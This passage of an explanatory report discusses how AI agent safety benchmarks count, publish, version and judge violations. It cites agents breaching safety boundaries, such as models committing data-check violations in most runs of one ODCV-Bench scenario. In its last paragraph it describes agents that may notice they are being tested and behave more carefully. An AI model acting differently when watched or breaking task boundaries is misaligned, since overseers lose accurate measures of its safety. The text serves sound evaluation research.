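Excess cost is likewise the violation rate multiplied by the average overshoot. Rabanser and colleagues give a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. An agent with low-severity violations in 40% of tasks and an agent with high-severity violations in 10% both have a risk of 0.1, so a benchmark should publish the violation rate and the average severity as well as their product. Rabanser and colleagues also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1%.

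A benchmark that reports how often violations occur also needs to state what counts as one violation. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach, 2026) describes a simulator that applied a penalty at every time step instead of once per event, which inflated a count of rejections by a factor of up to 125. Similarly, if an agent emails a confidential file to 50 people, the benchmark's designer has to decide whether that is one violation or 50.

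### Publish results for every task and attempt

Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories, and none reports the number of failed or skipped runs alongside its headline score. Liu recommends publishing the share of episodes that reached the grader. If HAL had shown that the grader scored only 51% of the general-purpose program's episodes, readers would have had reason to doubt the 13-point gap.

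For each attempt, a benchmark should publish whether the agent completed the task, what it violated, how severe the violation was and whether the grader ran. Readers could then apply either of BARC-Bench's rules and look up results for the kind of work they care about. For example, when the request didn't conflict with a safety boundary, GPT-6 Astra was safe on all five attempts at 96.4% of tasks involving files but only 65.6% of those involving communication.

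Published records also have to show who took each action. Liu found that HAL's archive mixed the grader's own actions with the agent's in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record showed a complete, correct solution. A count of violations from those records would have partly measured the grader's behavior.

Publishing a benchmark's tasks lets developers build them into their agents. HAL withdrew the results of a third agent program after finding benchmark tasks among the worked examples that the program gave to models. Designers can limit this problem by keeping the text of some tasks private while still publishing every outcome under a task number.

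### Version the tasks and the graders

Changing the grading code or the success criteria can reorder a leaderboard, even when the change is a correction. A fix to the grading of banking tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. An earlier release had changed the success criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks without a warning that scores were no longer comparable. When Liu applied the new criteria to old recordings, scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points and two models swapped places.

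Leaving a flawed benchmark unchanged would be worse than revising it. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. It is better to name the version of the tasks and the grader with every score, and to publish a table of scores before and after each change. τ²-bench did this for its banking fix and later gave version 2.0 a separate leaderboard. If a language model does the grading, its version and instructions should accompany the score too.

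### Where the comparison with simulated robots fails

Safety Gym's simulator tracks the robot's exact position, so it can compute the cost at every step without a judge. Deciding whether a calendar entry reveals too much about an employee takes judgement, and agent benchmarks often leave that to a language model. The verdicts of BARC-Bench's judge matched those of the majority of three human reviewers on 90% of 300 attempts. The reviewers could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree.

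Strict scoring magnifies a judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe attempts at random, a perfectly safe agent will fail about 10% of tasks under the five-attempt rule. Using a panel of judges helps with isolated mistakes. In 96.5% of ODCV-Bench runs, at least three of the four judges agreed on whether the run was a violation. But all four could make the same mistakes, and Li, Fung and colleagues did not check the panel's verdicts against human ones.

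The range of possible harms is also much wider for an agent that uses a computer. Safety Gym's designers could list every object that a robot might hit. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) points out that a check for a stolen file in one location finds nothing if the agent saves the file under another name. The paper compares a model that read the record of the agent's actions with one that inspected the computer afterwards. Across two test environments with 66 confirmed harms, the first model found 53%, and the two together found 94%. On a third benchmark, the model that inspected the computer raised false alarms in 14 of 86 harmless runs, compared with 6 for the other model.

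A low violation rate may therefore mean only that the designers didn't check for the harms that occurred. Setia and colleagues suggest using the more expensive inspection to discover new kinds of harm, then writing cheaper coded checks for them. The benchmark would then cover more harms over time, but scores from before and after each addition wouldn't be comparable.

Finally, an agent may notice that it is being tested. A language model can infer from invented company names and conveniently placed files that its environment is artificial. If it behaves more carefully as a result, its score will overstate how safe it is in real use. In ODCV-Bench, the setting had a large effect on behaviour. In two scenarios with nearly identical data checks, models committed violations in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. Li, Fung and colleagues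 suggest that perceived consequences and accountability may explain the difference. Their experiment didn't test whether models suspected an evaluation, but that suspicion could plausibly affect behaviour as much. Extra attempts and seeds wouldn't correct for it, since they would only measure the agent's behaviour under test more precisely.
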